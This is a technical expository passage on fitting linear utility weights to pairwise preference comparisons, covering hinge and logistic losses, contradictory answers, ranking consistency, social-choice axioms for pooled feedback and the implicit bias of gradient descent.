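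The last source of contradictory answers is a utility that is not linear in the features. Suppose a person's utility is 3√space + quiet, so that extra space matters less in a large flat. This person prefers (2, 1) to (1, 2), with d = (1, −1), and prefers (4, 2) to (5, 1), with d = (−1, 1). The two difference vectors are opposites, so no weights satisfy both comparisons, and their slacks add up to at least 2. The person has made no mistake and would give both answers again. Weights that fit the small flats fail on the large ones, so the slacks depend on the size of the flat. Adding √space as a feature removes the conflict.

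These patterns are easy to confuse. If later questions show better flats than earlier ones, as adaptive questions often do, a nonlinear utility looks like drift. Repeating an early question helps tell the two apart. Errors also shift the fitted weights, which in turn changes the slacks, and with more features than answers there may be no slack even if the person answered carelessly.

### Three answers that form a circle

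Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The difference vectors are

d₁ = (2, −1), d₂ = (−1, 2) and d₃ = (−1, −1),

and they sum to zero. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − w·d) is never less than 1 − w·d, so the total loss is at least

3 − w·(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = 3

for every weight vector. Zero weights reach this minimum and are also the shortest weights possible. The program therefore returns w = (0, 0) whatever the slack penalty C is. All three slacks equal 1, so they don't indicate which answer to doubt.

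Changing the loss does not help as long as it is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as the gap grows. The average of a convex loss over three gaps is at least its value at the average gap, which is zero here. So the logistic loss and the squared hinge loss also give zero weights.

Now suppose the person confirms the first two answers on another day, so that each counts twice. Swapping the two features swaps d₁ and d₂, so the best weights are equal and we can write w = (t, t). The objective is

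t² + C[4 max(0, 1 − t) + max(0, 1 + 2t)].

Between t = 0 and t = 1 this equals t² + C(5 − 2t), which is lowest at t = C. Above t = 1 it increases. The solution is therefore t = min(C, 1), so any C of at least 1 gives the same weights (1, 1) as before the contradiction. At those weights, the answer that C is better than A has a slack of 3, and the others have none.

If only A over B is confirmed, so that it counts twice and the others once, the program returns (0.4, −0.2) for any C of at least 0.2, the same weights it gave when A over B was the only answer. The other two comparisons together cancel one of the two copies of A over B, and the weights put both of those pairs in the wrong order.

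We may know that more space and more quiet are always better, but requiring non-negative weights doesn't change the solution for the original circle of answers. That solution sets every weight to zero, which already meets the requirement. Checking the answers before fitting is more useful. Flat C is worse than flat A on both features, so the answer that ranks C above A is the one to question.

Answers can be contradictory without ranking options in a circle. The hard-margin program has no solution exactly when we can multiply some of the difference vectors by positive numbers and get a sum of zero. The person with the √space utility gave such answers about four different flats. If a larger archive contains a circle, the program can still learn from the other answers. As long as the circle's three gaps stay below 1, its total slack is 3 whatever the weights are, so it doesn't affect which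 weights the program picks.

### One very wrong answer

When a comparison uses slack, the hinge loss pushes the weights in the direction of its difference vector d with a strength of C times the length of d. This strength is the same however large the violation is. Because it grows with the length of d, mistaken answers about very different options distort the weights the most.

Suppose a person answers A over B four times and B over C four times, and once clicks on flat (1, 1) instead of flat (6, 6) by mistake. The mistaken click has the difference vector (−5, −5). With w = (t, t), raising t slightly lowers the total slack of the eight correct answers by 8 times the increase, and raises the slack of the mistaken one by 10 times the increase. For any C of at least 0.1, the solution is therefore (−0.1, −0.1), which implies the person dislikes both space and quiet. With five copies of each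 correct answer, the weights are zero. It takes six copies and a C of at least 1 to get (1, 1) back.

Squaring the hinge loss gives such an answer even more influence, whereas a capped loss limits the damage. For example, we can replace the hinge loss with

min(2, max(0, 1 − w·d)),

which stops rising once the wrong option leads by more than 1. Beyond that point its slope is zero, so the comparison no longer influences the weights.

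For the circle of three answers, this can recover a useful solution. If the weights must be non-negative and C is above 1, the objective is lowest at weights (1, 1), where the loss is 0 for the first two answers and 2 for the third. The objective there is 1 + 2C, compared with 3C at zero weights.

However, the capped loss is not convex, so a solver may stop at weights that are better than those nearby but not the best overall. This happens here if the solver starts at zero weights, because any small step away leaves the total loss at 3 and makes w longer. The dual program and the guarantee of a single solution also depend on convexity. If we allow negative weights and set C to 1, the capped program has two equally good solutions, (−1, 0), which contradicts A over B, and (0, −1), which contradicts B over C.

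A cap also treats a surprising but correct answer the same way as a slip. If the first few answers have led to poor weights, the cap disregards the answers most able to correct them, because those have the largest slacks. It seems safer to start from the ordinary hinge solution and ask the person about the answers with the largest slacks.

*Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) analyzes a smooth version of the cap, the loss 1 − tanh(k w·d), which runs from 0 for a large correct gap to 2 for a large wrong one. The number k determines how sharply the loss changes in between. The loss never becomes completely flat, so a badly violated comparison still has a slight influence.

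### The noise experiments of 2005

Evgeniou, Boussios and Zacharia tested the support vector method under noise in *Generalized Robust Conjoint Estimation*. They compared it with logistic regression, hierarchical Bayes and the polyhedral methods, using simulated consumers of a kind that was standard in marketing research. The support vector method handled noise significantly better than logistic regression and the polyhedral methods.

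A chapter by Toubia, Evgeniou and colleagues adds a comparison with a stronger version of hierarchical Bayes that requires positive weights. This version beat the support vector method when product attributes did not interact, but consistently lost to it when they did. According to the 2005 abstract, however, the support vector method was never worse than the best of its three rivals. The two accounts probably refer to different versions of hierarchical Bayes, since requiring positive weights improves that method considerably.

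The polyhedral methods did badly because they give fit an infinite weight, a property Toubia and colleagues point out. They first fit the answers as closely as possible, and only then choose among the utility weights that achieve that fit. This problem has little to do with the hinge loss. Evgeniou and his coauthors instead chose the balance between fit and length by cross-validation, so noisier answers could lead to a stronger length penalty.

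The advantage over logistic regression may have the same source. Toubia and colleagues describe the traditional methods for fitting one person at a time as neither penalizing complexity nor drawing on other people's answers. If the 2005 logistic regression had no length penalty, the two methods differed in both penalty and loss function. The experiment is then good evidence for penalizing length when answers are noisy, but weak evidence for the hinge loss over the logistic loss. The simulated consumers also made random errors around a fixed utility, so the experiment did not test preferences that drift over time.

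### Errors that affect the next question

Keswani and colleagues simulated all four problems, apart from slips unrelated to the utility gap, to test whether choosing questions adaptively still helps. They fitted a linear support vector machine to difference vectors after 5 to 50 comparisons and measured how many of 1,000 new comparisons it predicted correctly. Each setting had 50 simulated people. They compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One used the near-tie rule, and the other was a Bayesian method that asked the question expected to give the most information about the person's preferences.

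The Bayesian method outperformed random questions even under strong response noise, but the near-tie method helped only when that noise was weak. With preference noise, neither method was noticeably better than random questions at nearly every noise level. This is plausible because both methods estimate one fixed set of weights, and under preference noise each answer comes from a slightly different set.

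Drift was most harmful when there were many features and the change came late. In one simulation, people switched from using all the features to using only their most important one. With five features and a switch after ten questions, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning within about ten more questions. With ten features and a switch after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods did no better than random questioning for the rest of the 50 questions, and sometimes did worse. The answers given before the switch had determined both the fitted weights and which questions came next.

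Keswani and colleagues tested nonlinear utilities by simulating people who followed if-then rules, valued some features more in combination, or used features unavailable to the program. As the true utility departed further from the linear form, accuracy fell and adaptive questions helped less. For people with if-then rules and few features, both adaptive methods performed about the same as random questions or worse.

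In the kidney study, real people's answers varied and their weights changed, but not necessarily in the ways simulated here. If we suspect that the weights are drifting, it is reasonable to mix some random questions into an adaptive interview and check whether the weights predict the latest answers as well as the earlier ones.

### Why near-ties can be arbitrarily expensive

When every answer is correct, there is an upper limit on the number of comparisons needed to reach a given prediction accuracy, and it holds for any source of pairs. Ge and colleagues prove that no such limit exists whenever the chance of a wrong answer rises smoothly to one half as the difference in utility between the two options shrinks to zero, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model.

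The proof uses a source that always presents the same pair of nearly tied options. To predict their true order, we have to find out which option wins more often, like detecting a slight bias in a coin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks the better option 50.25% of the time if the utility gap is 0.01. It then takes about 108,000 answers for the majority to be right with 95% probability, and about 10.8 million if the gap is 0.001. The gap can be as small as we like, so there is no upper limit on the number of answers needed.

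This applies to the worst-case source of pairs, and to a measure of error that counts every misordered pair equally, however small the difference in utility. Choosing the wrong option from the pair above would lower the person's utility by only 0.01, so an algorithm can fail by this measure and still give good recommendations.

Dragone and colleagues prove a regret guarantee for the Choice Perceptron by assuming only that a person is at least as likely to choose a better option as a worse one, which is a weaker assumption than the Bradley–Terry model. If the person picks the better of two options with probability p and the utility gap is g, the update has an expected dot product of (2p − 1)g with the true weights. Near a tie both factors are small, so we learn almost nothing from the answer, but it does no harm on average.

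Ge and colleagues also show when accurate prediction becomes affordable again. It takes two conditions. The first, the Tsybakov noise condition, requires questions that are almost coin tosses to be rare. For every t up to ½, the share of pairs with an error probability of at least ½ − t must not exceed

A·t^(α/(1 − α)),

where A and α are fixed numbers and α lies between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the utility gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the person follows the Bradley–Terry model. The error probability exceeds 49% only for gaps below 0.04, or 4% of the pairs. Halving t roughly halves this share, so the condition holds with α = ½.

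The second condition is that the pairs vary in a well-behaved way. They must spread equally in every direction, must not pile up at any point or leave a hole around the center, and must rarely be extreme. Under both conditions, a known algorithm needs a number of comparisons on the order of

(mUA/(RLε))^(c/α) · log(1/δ).

Here m is the number of features, ε is the permitted share of wrong predictions, δ is the risk of failure, U, R and L describe how the pairs are spread, and c is a constant. The number grows as a power of m/ε instead of exponentially, but the power is large when α is small, that is, when near-ties are common. For the Bradley–Terry model, Ge and colleagues prove that the second condition implies the first, because well-spread pairs are seldom close to ties.

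This guarantee is for an algorithm other than the support vector machine, so it shows that learning is possible but not that the quadratic program achieves it. The conditions also assume that pairs are drawn at random. A questionnaire that deliberately asks about near-ties violates the first condition and needs another way to handle noise, such as repeating questions.

### Losses that miss the best ranking

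Minimizing the hinge loss can produce the wrong order even with unlimited data. This can happen even in two-level ranking, where every option is labeled good or bad and the aim is to place good options above bad ones. With noisy labels, the same option may be labeled good on one occasion and bad on another. The best ranking orders the options by their probability of being labeled good. A loss is consistent if minimizing it always leads to this ranking as the data grow without limit.

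Uematsu and Lee proved that the pairwise hinge loss is not consistent, and Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, gave a simpler proof with three options. Suppose P, Q and R are good with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. If we turn every good and bad label on two different options into a comparison, the comparisons occur in these proportions:

| Pair | Better option wins | Worse option wins |
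|---|---|---|
| Q against P | 60 | 40 |
| R against P | 75 | 25 |
| R against Q | 60 | 30 |

The total hinge loss reaches its minimum of 210 at the scores P = 0, Q = 0 and R = 1, so minimizing it ties P and Q. The scores 0, 1 and 2 give the right order but have a loss of 215. Starting from the tied scores, raising Q and R together by a small amount a would reduce the loss by 20a on Q against P, but add 25a on the occasions when P beat R. Raising Q alone would give the same 20a reduction, but add 30a on Q against R.

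The logistic loss avoids the tie and gives scores of 0, 0.41 and 1.10. The squared hinge loss gives about 0, 0.19 and 0.51, also in the right order. Gao and Zhou prove that, in two-level ranking, both losses are consistent, and so is a hinge loss whose corner is rounded off even slightly. The corner at a gap of 1 therefore causes the failure.

The proof is about labels, but the example also applies to a single person. Someone with utilities of 0, 0.41 and 1.10 who follows the Bradley–Terry model would give answers in the proportions in the table. The result assumes unlimited answers, a separate score for each option and no length penalty, and it does not show how often such ties occur in practice. It also depends on noise, because Gao and Zhou show that the hinge loss is consistent if an option's label never changes.

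Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, reach a broader negative conclusion. They allow any mixture of comparisons, each with its own importance, and look for the scores that minimize the total importance of the misordered comparisons. Finding these scores is NP-hard, so no loss that a computer can minimize quickly is consistent in every case, unless P = NP. They then consider only cases where the best ranking is easy to find. In these low-noise cases, if X beats Y and Y beats Z on balance, then X's net lead over Z is at least the sum of the other two leads. Even here, they prove that no convex loss on the score differences is consistent, including losses that require a larger margin for stronger preferences.

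Suppose X beats Y in all of 4 comparisons, Y beats Z in their only comparison, and X beats Z by 105 to 100. The net leads are 4, 1 and 5, so this is a low-noise case. The order X, Y, Z misorders 100 comparisons, fewer than any other order. The hinge loss ties Y and Z. The logistic loss reverses them, scoring X at 1.40, Z at 1.34 and Y at 0, because the many comparisons between X and Z are almost evenly split and keep those two scores close, while X's clear wins over Y push Y's score down. Multiplying all the counts by a million would not change these rankings.

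This is compatible with Gao and Zhou's finding that the logistic loss is consistent, because their comparisons come from a different source. In two-level ranking, one number per option determines all the proportions, and the logistic loss recovers those numbers. No such numbers produce the proportions for X, Y and Z. Whether the logistic ranking is wrong here is also debatable. If X and Z are about equal and X always beats Y, it is reasonable to guess that Z would usually beat Y, despite one answer to the contrary. The theorem assumes that the right goal is to misorder as few comparisons as possible.

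Duchi and colleagues propose combining the comparisons before fitting anything. One simple way is to score each option by its wins minus its losses. X, Y and Z then score 9, −3 and −6, which is the right order, and we could fit a utility to these scores. Their guarantee requires many judgments about the same set of options. In an archive of forty comparisons where no pair appears twice, there is little to combine. The problem is more relevant when many people judge the same options and disagree.

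Most of these results let every option have its own score, whereas a linear utility computes all the scores from a few features. Mao and colleagues argue that consistency therefore guarantees little for the utilities people fit in practice. If the weights have limited length, two options with nearly the same features must have nearly the same utility, and no useful guarantee can cover such pairs. They let the program abstain, for a fixed penalty, when two options lie within a distance γ of each other. If W is the greatest permitted length of the weight vector, the excess ranking error on the remaining pairs is at most the excess hinge loss divided by the smaller of Wγ and 1. With W = 2 and γ = 0.1, that is five times the excess hinge loss. The bound also includes terms for how far the best permitted utility falls short of an ideal answer to each pair, and these can be large.

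In a test on small photographs, which used an exponential loss, abstaining made little difference. With a penalty of 0.1 per abstention, the total loss fell from 8.33% without abstaining to 8.25% at the best distance tested, a change smaller than the variation between runs. With a penalty of 0.3 or more, abstaining never lowered the loss. When a person is choosing a flat, the model could abstain on a near-tie by showing both options.

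## Fitting one set of weights to several people

An archive pooled from several people can contain contradictions even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose one person cares mostly about space and another mostly about quiet, so they choose differently between the same two flats. The program allows for this with slack, just as it does for a slip or a change of mind. If the archive doesn't record who gave each answer, we can't tell two consistent people from one erratic person.

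In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons also treats conflicting answers as noisy observations of one shared truth. But people who label text also disagree because the text is ambiguous or their values differ, according to research reviewed in *Hidden Consensus* (2026). Collecting more answers averages out noise but doesn't resolve these disagreements.

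### Who counts for how much

Suppose people choose between a larger flat and a quieter one, with d = (1, −1) for anyone who prefers the larger. If 21 answers favor the larger flat and 20 favor the quieter, the program returns the weights (0.5, −0.5) for any C of at least 0.5. The 21 answers get their full gap of 1, and the other 20 each have a slack of 2. If one person gave the 21 answers and another gave the 20, the weights would match the first person's preference only because that person answered one more question. Dividing C for each person's answers by the number of answers that person gave would prevent this.

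The result also depends on which pairs each person saw. Suppose two people choose the larger flat, each with d = (1, −1), and a third chooses the quieter flat from a pair that differs three times as much, with d = (−3, 3). For any C of at least 1/6, the program returns (−1/6, 1/6), which ranks the third person's pair correctly and the other two pairs incorrectly. This happens because the third person's flats differed more, and that person's preference may be no stronger than the others'.

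### Two minimum requirements

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied it to utilities with shared features and called the resulting problem linear social choice. Each person ranks the options by their own weight vector, and the combined ranking must also come from a single weight vector. They consider two requirements:

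- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers x to y, the combined ranking puts x above y.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some weight vector can produce it, the combined ranking is that one.

Every standard voting rule satisfies the first requirement, but only some satisfy the second. The second has two conditions because majority preferences can be circular, and because linear weights may be unable to express a majority ranking. Suppose options have three features, and a compromise option scores ¼ on each. Every other option scores 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. Each of three people has a different favorite and ranks the compromise second, so the compromise beats every other option by at least two votes to one. But its utility is a quarter of the sum of the weights, which is always less than the largest absolute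 weight, so some other option always ranks above it.

### How the loss trades away a unanimous comparison

Ge and colleagues prove that minimizing the total loss over everyone's comparisons can violate both requirements, even when every person has ranked every option. The theorem applies to any convex loss that can fall below its value at a tie, provided the loss is strictly convex or never rises as the gap grows. This includes the hinge, squared hinge and logistic losses.

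An example with the hinge loss and four people illustrates their construction. Three people have weights (1, 1). The fourth has weights (−1, 0), so this person dislikes the first feature and ignores the second.

1. Start with the options a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). The first three people rank them a, b, c, and the fourth ranks them c, b, a. For each pair, the total loss is lowest when the gap is exactly 1, because a wider gap only adds to the fourth person's slack. The gap between a and c is the sum of the other two, so all three can't equal 1. The best gaps are 1, 1 and 2, and only w = (1, 0) produces them. The second feature gets no weight, although three of the four people value it as much as the first.
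2. Add a near copy of each option: a′ = (1.9, 1), b′ = (0.9, 1) and c′ = (−0.1, 0.2). Each of the original comparisons now appears in four similar versions, which keeps the weights close to (1, 0).
3. Compare c′ with c. It scores 0.1 lower on the first feature and 0.2 higher on the second. The first three people gain 0.1 from choosing c′, and so does the fourth, who dislikes the first feature. All four prefer c′.

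Fitting all 15 pairs gives w = (0.91, 0.09), so c′ has a utility of −0.07 and ranks below c, whose utility is 0. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the weights (1, 1) produce the majority's ranking, which is a, a′, b, b′, c′, c.

The best weights that don't put c above c′ are (0.71, 0.36). They would lower the loss on that pair by 0.29 but raise the loss on the other 14 pairs by 0.89, so the program chooses weights that violate the unanimous comparison. The length penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. The ranking support vector machine returns the same weights, (0.91, 0.09), for every C from 0.31 upward. At C = 0.06 it happens to rank c′ above c, by 0.005.

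(The published proof uses a smaller gain on the second feature, for which people with weights (1, 1) would actually prefer c. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector and that correcting it restores the result.)

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the length of the weight vector to a limited budget. When people disagree, a longer weight vector raises the loss for whoever is overruled, so the vector can't keep growing until every utility gap is wide enough. Comparisons in common directions, or with long difference vectors, have the most influence on how the limited length is divided among directions. The difference vector between c′ and c has a length of only 0.22, compared with 2.24 between a and c.

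An explicit limit on the length of the weight vector can cause the same failure with just one person, as they show for the logistic loss. The failure also occurs with the ranking support vector machine. Suppose a person with weights (0.5, 1) ranks the options (1, 0), (−0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0) in that order. With C = 0.4, the ranking support vector machine returns the weights (0.8, 0), which reverse the last two options even though the person's answers are consistent.

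This failure would not occur without the shared weights. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each option could have its own score, the Bradley–Terry model would rank options by how often they win against a randomly drawn alternative. An option that everyone prefers to another would then always rank above it.

### Counting votes before fitting weights

One possible fix is to take a majority vote on each pair and fit the weights only to the winning answers. Ge and colleagues show that this restores pairwise majority consistency, but that no linear rule using only the majority's answers can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their proof uses nine options, one of which beats all the others but can't come first under any weights. The rule therefore has to rank some other option above it, and whichever option that is, five people could produce the same majorities while all preferring the majority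 winner to that option.

Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, also takes unanimous agreement into account:

1. Give each option a score equal to the number of other options it beats by majority.
2. Take the option with the highest score and use a linear program to check whether any weights can rank it first while respecting every unanimous comparison. If not, try the option with the next highest score.
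3. Fill the second place in the same way, keeping the first fixed, and continue down the ranking.

For the six options above, the scores are 5 for a, 4 for a′, and so on down to 1 for c′ and 0 for c. The weights (1, 1) can produce this order, so the rule returns that order. The rule satisfies both requirements, and it always ranks an option first if more than half the people do.

The rule takes little computation, at most about 800 small linear programs for 40 options. The data are more of a problem, because although the rule doesn't need complete rankings, it does need the majority's answer for every pair and a record of which pairs are unanimous. In an archive with one answer per pair, every answer would count as unanimous. Nasipuri and colleagues add that the rule can't fill even the first place if no weights satisfy all the unanimous comparisons. Ge and colleagues exclude this case by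 assuming that everyone's ranking is exactly linear.

The rule also treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority. It lacks separability, which means that even if two groups each produce the same ranking, pooling their votes can produce a different one.

### Richer utilities and better-chosen comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy investigate whether Pareto optimality can be restored while still minimizing a loss, and show that making the utility more flexible isn't enough. For polynomials of any fixed degree, they construct options and three people for which the fitted utility violates both requirements, and eight options are enough for degree 2. Neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters can also violate Pareto optimality. These proofs require a strictly convex loss, so they cover the logistic loss but not the hinge loss.

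However, each counterexample is built for a particular degree or width. With a fixed set of options, adding enough features can remove the conflict. Nasipuri and colleagues show that linear weights can produce any ranking if the number of options is at most one more than the number of features and the options are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). This result helps little when we want to rank many new options.

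Changing the comparisons works better, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear utilities satisfy Pareto optimality under these conditions:

- the difference vectors point in every direction equally often;
- they all have the same length;
- everyone's answers cover all directions and follow a linear utility, and at least two people's weights point in different directions;
- the loss is convex, never rises as the gap grows, has a lower limit, and is differentiable with a downward slope at a tie.

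Under these conditions, among weight vectors of the same length, a person's loss is lower the closer the vector points to that person's own weights. Suppose the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference. We could then tilt them toward the difference vector that everyone prefers, keeping their length fixed, so that they point closer to every person's weights. This would lower everyone's loss, so the original weights were not optimal. The argument also holds with a length penalty, since the length doesn't change. The theorem doesn't cover the hinge loss because it has a corner, but it does cover a version with the corner rounded.

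The guarantee covers all possible comparisons, including those nobody answered. Equal lengths are easy to arrange by dividing each difference vector by its length before fitting. If the lengths vary, Pareto optimality can fail for the logistic loss even when the directions are uniform, as Hollender and Kraiczy show. Uniform directions are harder to achieve. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving rare directions more weight or collecting more comparisons there, but they don't calculate how many comparisons a finite archive would need. An adaptive questionnaire makes the directions less uniform because it concentrates on a few informative ones.

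Pairwise majority consistency can still fail in this setting, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that we should want it. If two groups have different weights, the requirement makes the result jump from one group's weights to the other's as soon as the other group becomes the larger one. A compromise between the two may be preferable.

### How much a worst case matters

The counterexamples show that violations can happen, but not how often. Nasipuri and colleagues measured this on data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They represented each statement by 768 features and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model to samples of 500 topics. The model reversed 2.2% of the unanimous pairs and 22.7% of the pairs with a non-unanimous majority. Their percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous.

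Nasipuri and colleagues' own method adds a separate slack to each option's utility and uses a linear program to keep the total slack small. It also penalizes the linear part for falling short of the required gap, which amounts to a hinge loss on the majority's answers. The resulting weights reversed 0.4% of the unanimous pairs and 1.7% of the divided ones. The improvement is large, but they counted errors on the same pairs they used for fitting, and their method fits the majority answers directly while the Bradley–Terry model fits the individual ones. The result therefore doesn't show how well either method would rank new statements.

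Unanimity also becomes rarer as more people answer. Hollender and Kraiczy think the requirement matters most when a chatbot's answers are judged by a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, instead of by people. Halpern and colleagues argue that it matters even if full agreement is rare, because a method that violates it ignores the strongest consensus people can express.

In the six-option example, each person loses only 0.1 units of utility when c ranks above c′, but the loss can be much larger when the same weights rank new options. An option at (−5, 10) would give each of the four people 5 more units of utility than c, yet the fitted weights score it 3.6 units below c. We should therefore be most careful when using pooled weights to search for options unlike those in the archive.

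### Keeping separate weights

If each person can have a different flat, we only need to pool people's answers when someone has given just a few, so that the other answers can help estimate that person's weights. A shared robot or a rule for allocating organs needs one ranking, but we can still fit each person separately and combine the weights afterwards.

Averaging the weights guarantees Pareto optimality as long as each separate fit gets the unanimous comparisons right. If w·d is positive for every person's weights, it is also positive for their average. For the four people above, scaling each weight vector to length 1 and averaging gives (0.28, 0.53), which ranks c′ above c. Without the scaling, people who compared similar options would count for more, because the support vector method gives them longer weight vectors. Using equal lengths is still a choice about how much each person counts,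 and we can't determine from the comparisons whether that choice is fair.

Averaging people's weights can produce a ranking that most of them disagree with. If two people care only about space and a third cares only about quiet, the average weights are 2/3 for space and 1/3 for quiet. The third person's choice then ranks higher whenever its advantage in quiet is more than twice its disadvantage in space. This violates pairwise majority consistency, but it may be a reasonable compromise.

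Fitting each person's weights separately takes many answers per person, but estimating the average weights doesn't. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that one comparison per person is enough if we can sample many people and ask about any direction. The average weights then identify the option with the highest average utility. But we can't tell from one answer each how widely utilities vary, or whether an option suits everyone moderately well or pleases half the people a lot and upsets the rest. With two comparisons per person, we can recover the whole distribution of weights, provided the dataset records which answers came from the same person. Datasets for training chatbots typically don't record this.

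## Support vector fit or probability model

Logistic regression and the support vector method both fit a linear utility to the same difference vectors. They differ only in the loss they apply to each comparison, which affects how much easy comparisons influence the fit and whether we can read a prediction as a probability.

### Hinge and logistic loss

The logistic loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives the probability that a person prefers option x to option y as

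P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·d)), where d = φ(x) − φ(y).

If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole archive is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so maximizing the archive's probability over w means minimizing the total of log(1 + exp(−w·d)). The length of w now determines how consistently the person answers. For a pair with a utility gap of 1, doubling every weight raises the chance of picking the better option from 73% to 88%, while the person's tastes stay the same.

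The model extends to longer lists, where the probability of choosing x is exp(u(x)) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all the options. A choice from five products then adds one term to the objective, whereas the ranking program turns it into four comparisons.

The table compares the two losses. "Pull" is the strength with which a comparison pushes the weights along its difference vector d.

| Gap w·d | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Hinge pull | Logistic pull | Probability of the answer |
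|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 2.13 | 1 | 0.88 | 12% |
| −1 | 2 | 1.31 | 1 | 0.73 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.12 | 88% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 98% |

The logistic pull equals the probability the model gives to the answer the person did not choose. This probability never reaches zero, so even an easy comparison has some influence. Suppose a person prefers flat (3, 1) to flat (1, 2), and flat (1, 2) to flat (2, 0), where the scores are for space and quiet. With the penalty C = 1, the support vector method returns weights (1, 1) and penalized logistic regression returns (0.40, 0.40). The person then also prefers flat (3, 0) to flat (0, 1). The support vector weights already give this pair a gap of 2, so they don't change. The logistic weights become (0.66, 0.43), so space now counts about one and a half times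 as much as quiet.

This is an improvement if the utility is linear, because the easy answer then contains information that the hinge loss ignores. If the utility is linear only among similar flats, answers about very different flats can distort the weights where we need them most.

The logistic loss does not protect against mistaken answers, because its slope approaches 1 in size for a badly wrong answer, just like the hinge loss. The earlier archive had six answers each for A over B and B over C, and one mistaken click on flat (1, 1) instead of flat (6, 6). The support vector method could still recover the weights (1, 1) from it, but logistic regression without a penalty returns about (0.04, 0.04). Those weights give A over B a probability of only 51%, although the person chose A all six times.

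Only the logistic loss uses the proportions of conflicting answers. If a person picks A over B in 70 of 100 repetitions, the logistic loss on that pair is lowest at a gap of 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 70%. The hinge loss is lowest at a gap of 1, whether the person picks A 51, 70 or 99 times. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes logistic fitting as adjusting the predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data.

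With a short archive, however, the probabilities depend mostly on the penalty. For the first two answers about the three flats, the probability of A over B is 60% at C = 1, 84% at C = 10 and 97% at C = 100. We can't determine from these answers which probability is right, because the person gave each answer only once.

### The limit of a long logistic fit

Suppose some weights satisfy every comparison, and we fit the logistic loss without a length penalty. Doubling those weights always lowers the loss, so it has no minimum and the weights grow forever. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the direction in which they grow. They studied gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. After t steps, the weights are

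w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the hard-margin support vector solution and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. Since log t keeps growing, the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ. This holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size, although the program never mentions a margin.

A comparison with a large gap pulls on the weights with a strength close to exp(−gap). If one comparison has a gap of 5 and another a gap of 10, the first pulls about 150 times as hard. In the long run, the weights therefore grow almost entirely along the difference vectors with the smallest gaps. The dual program gives the support vector solution in the same form, as a sum of those vectors with non-negative multipliers.

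The convergence is very slow. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance between the two directions falls only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this can explain why a classifier's predictions often improve with further training even after it gets every training example right.

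They also warn against using the loss on held-out data to decide when to stop. As the weights grow, the gap for each wrongly ordered held-out pair becomes more negative, so the loss on that pair rises even if fewer pairs are wrong. They trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between pass 50 and the end, the held-out error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theorem doesn't cover a whole neural network, but it predicts this pattern. A model fitted to preferences can likewise keep getting better at ranking while its probabilities get worse. In the limit, it predicts every answer with near certainty.

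The logistic solution also approaches the maximum-margin direction as the length penalty weakens. In the example with the extra easy comparison, space counts 1.5 times as much as quiet at C = 1, 1.05 times at C = 10 and 1.004 times at C = 100. With a penalty of fixed strength, the logistic solution generally differs from the maximum-margin one.

The two methods therefore agree on the ranking when the answers are consistent and we either run gradient descent for a very long time or make the penalty very weak. They can differ when we stop early, keep a noticeable penalty or have contradictory answers. The optimizer also matters. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, did not reach the maximum-margin direction even after two million passes.

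So the theorem probably explains little about the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that developers most commonly make a single pass through the comparisons, to avoid overfitting. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two passes with a variant of Adam.

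### Keeping a distribution over the weights

A probability model also allows a Bayesian fit, which keeps a distribution over the weights and updates it after each answer, as some of the robot methods did. If the weights start with a normal distribution of variance C around zero, the result is proportional to

exp(−‖w‖²/(2C)) · Π 1/(1 + exp(−w·dᵢ)),

where Π means the product over all comparisons. The peak of this distribution is the penalized logistic solution, so C becomes a statement about how large we expected the weights to be before the first answer.

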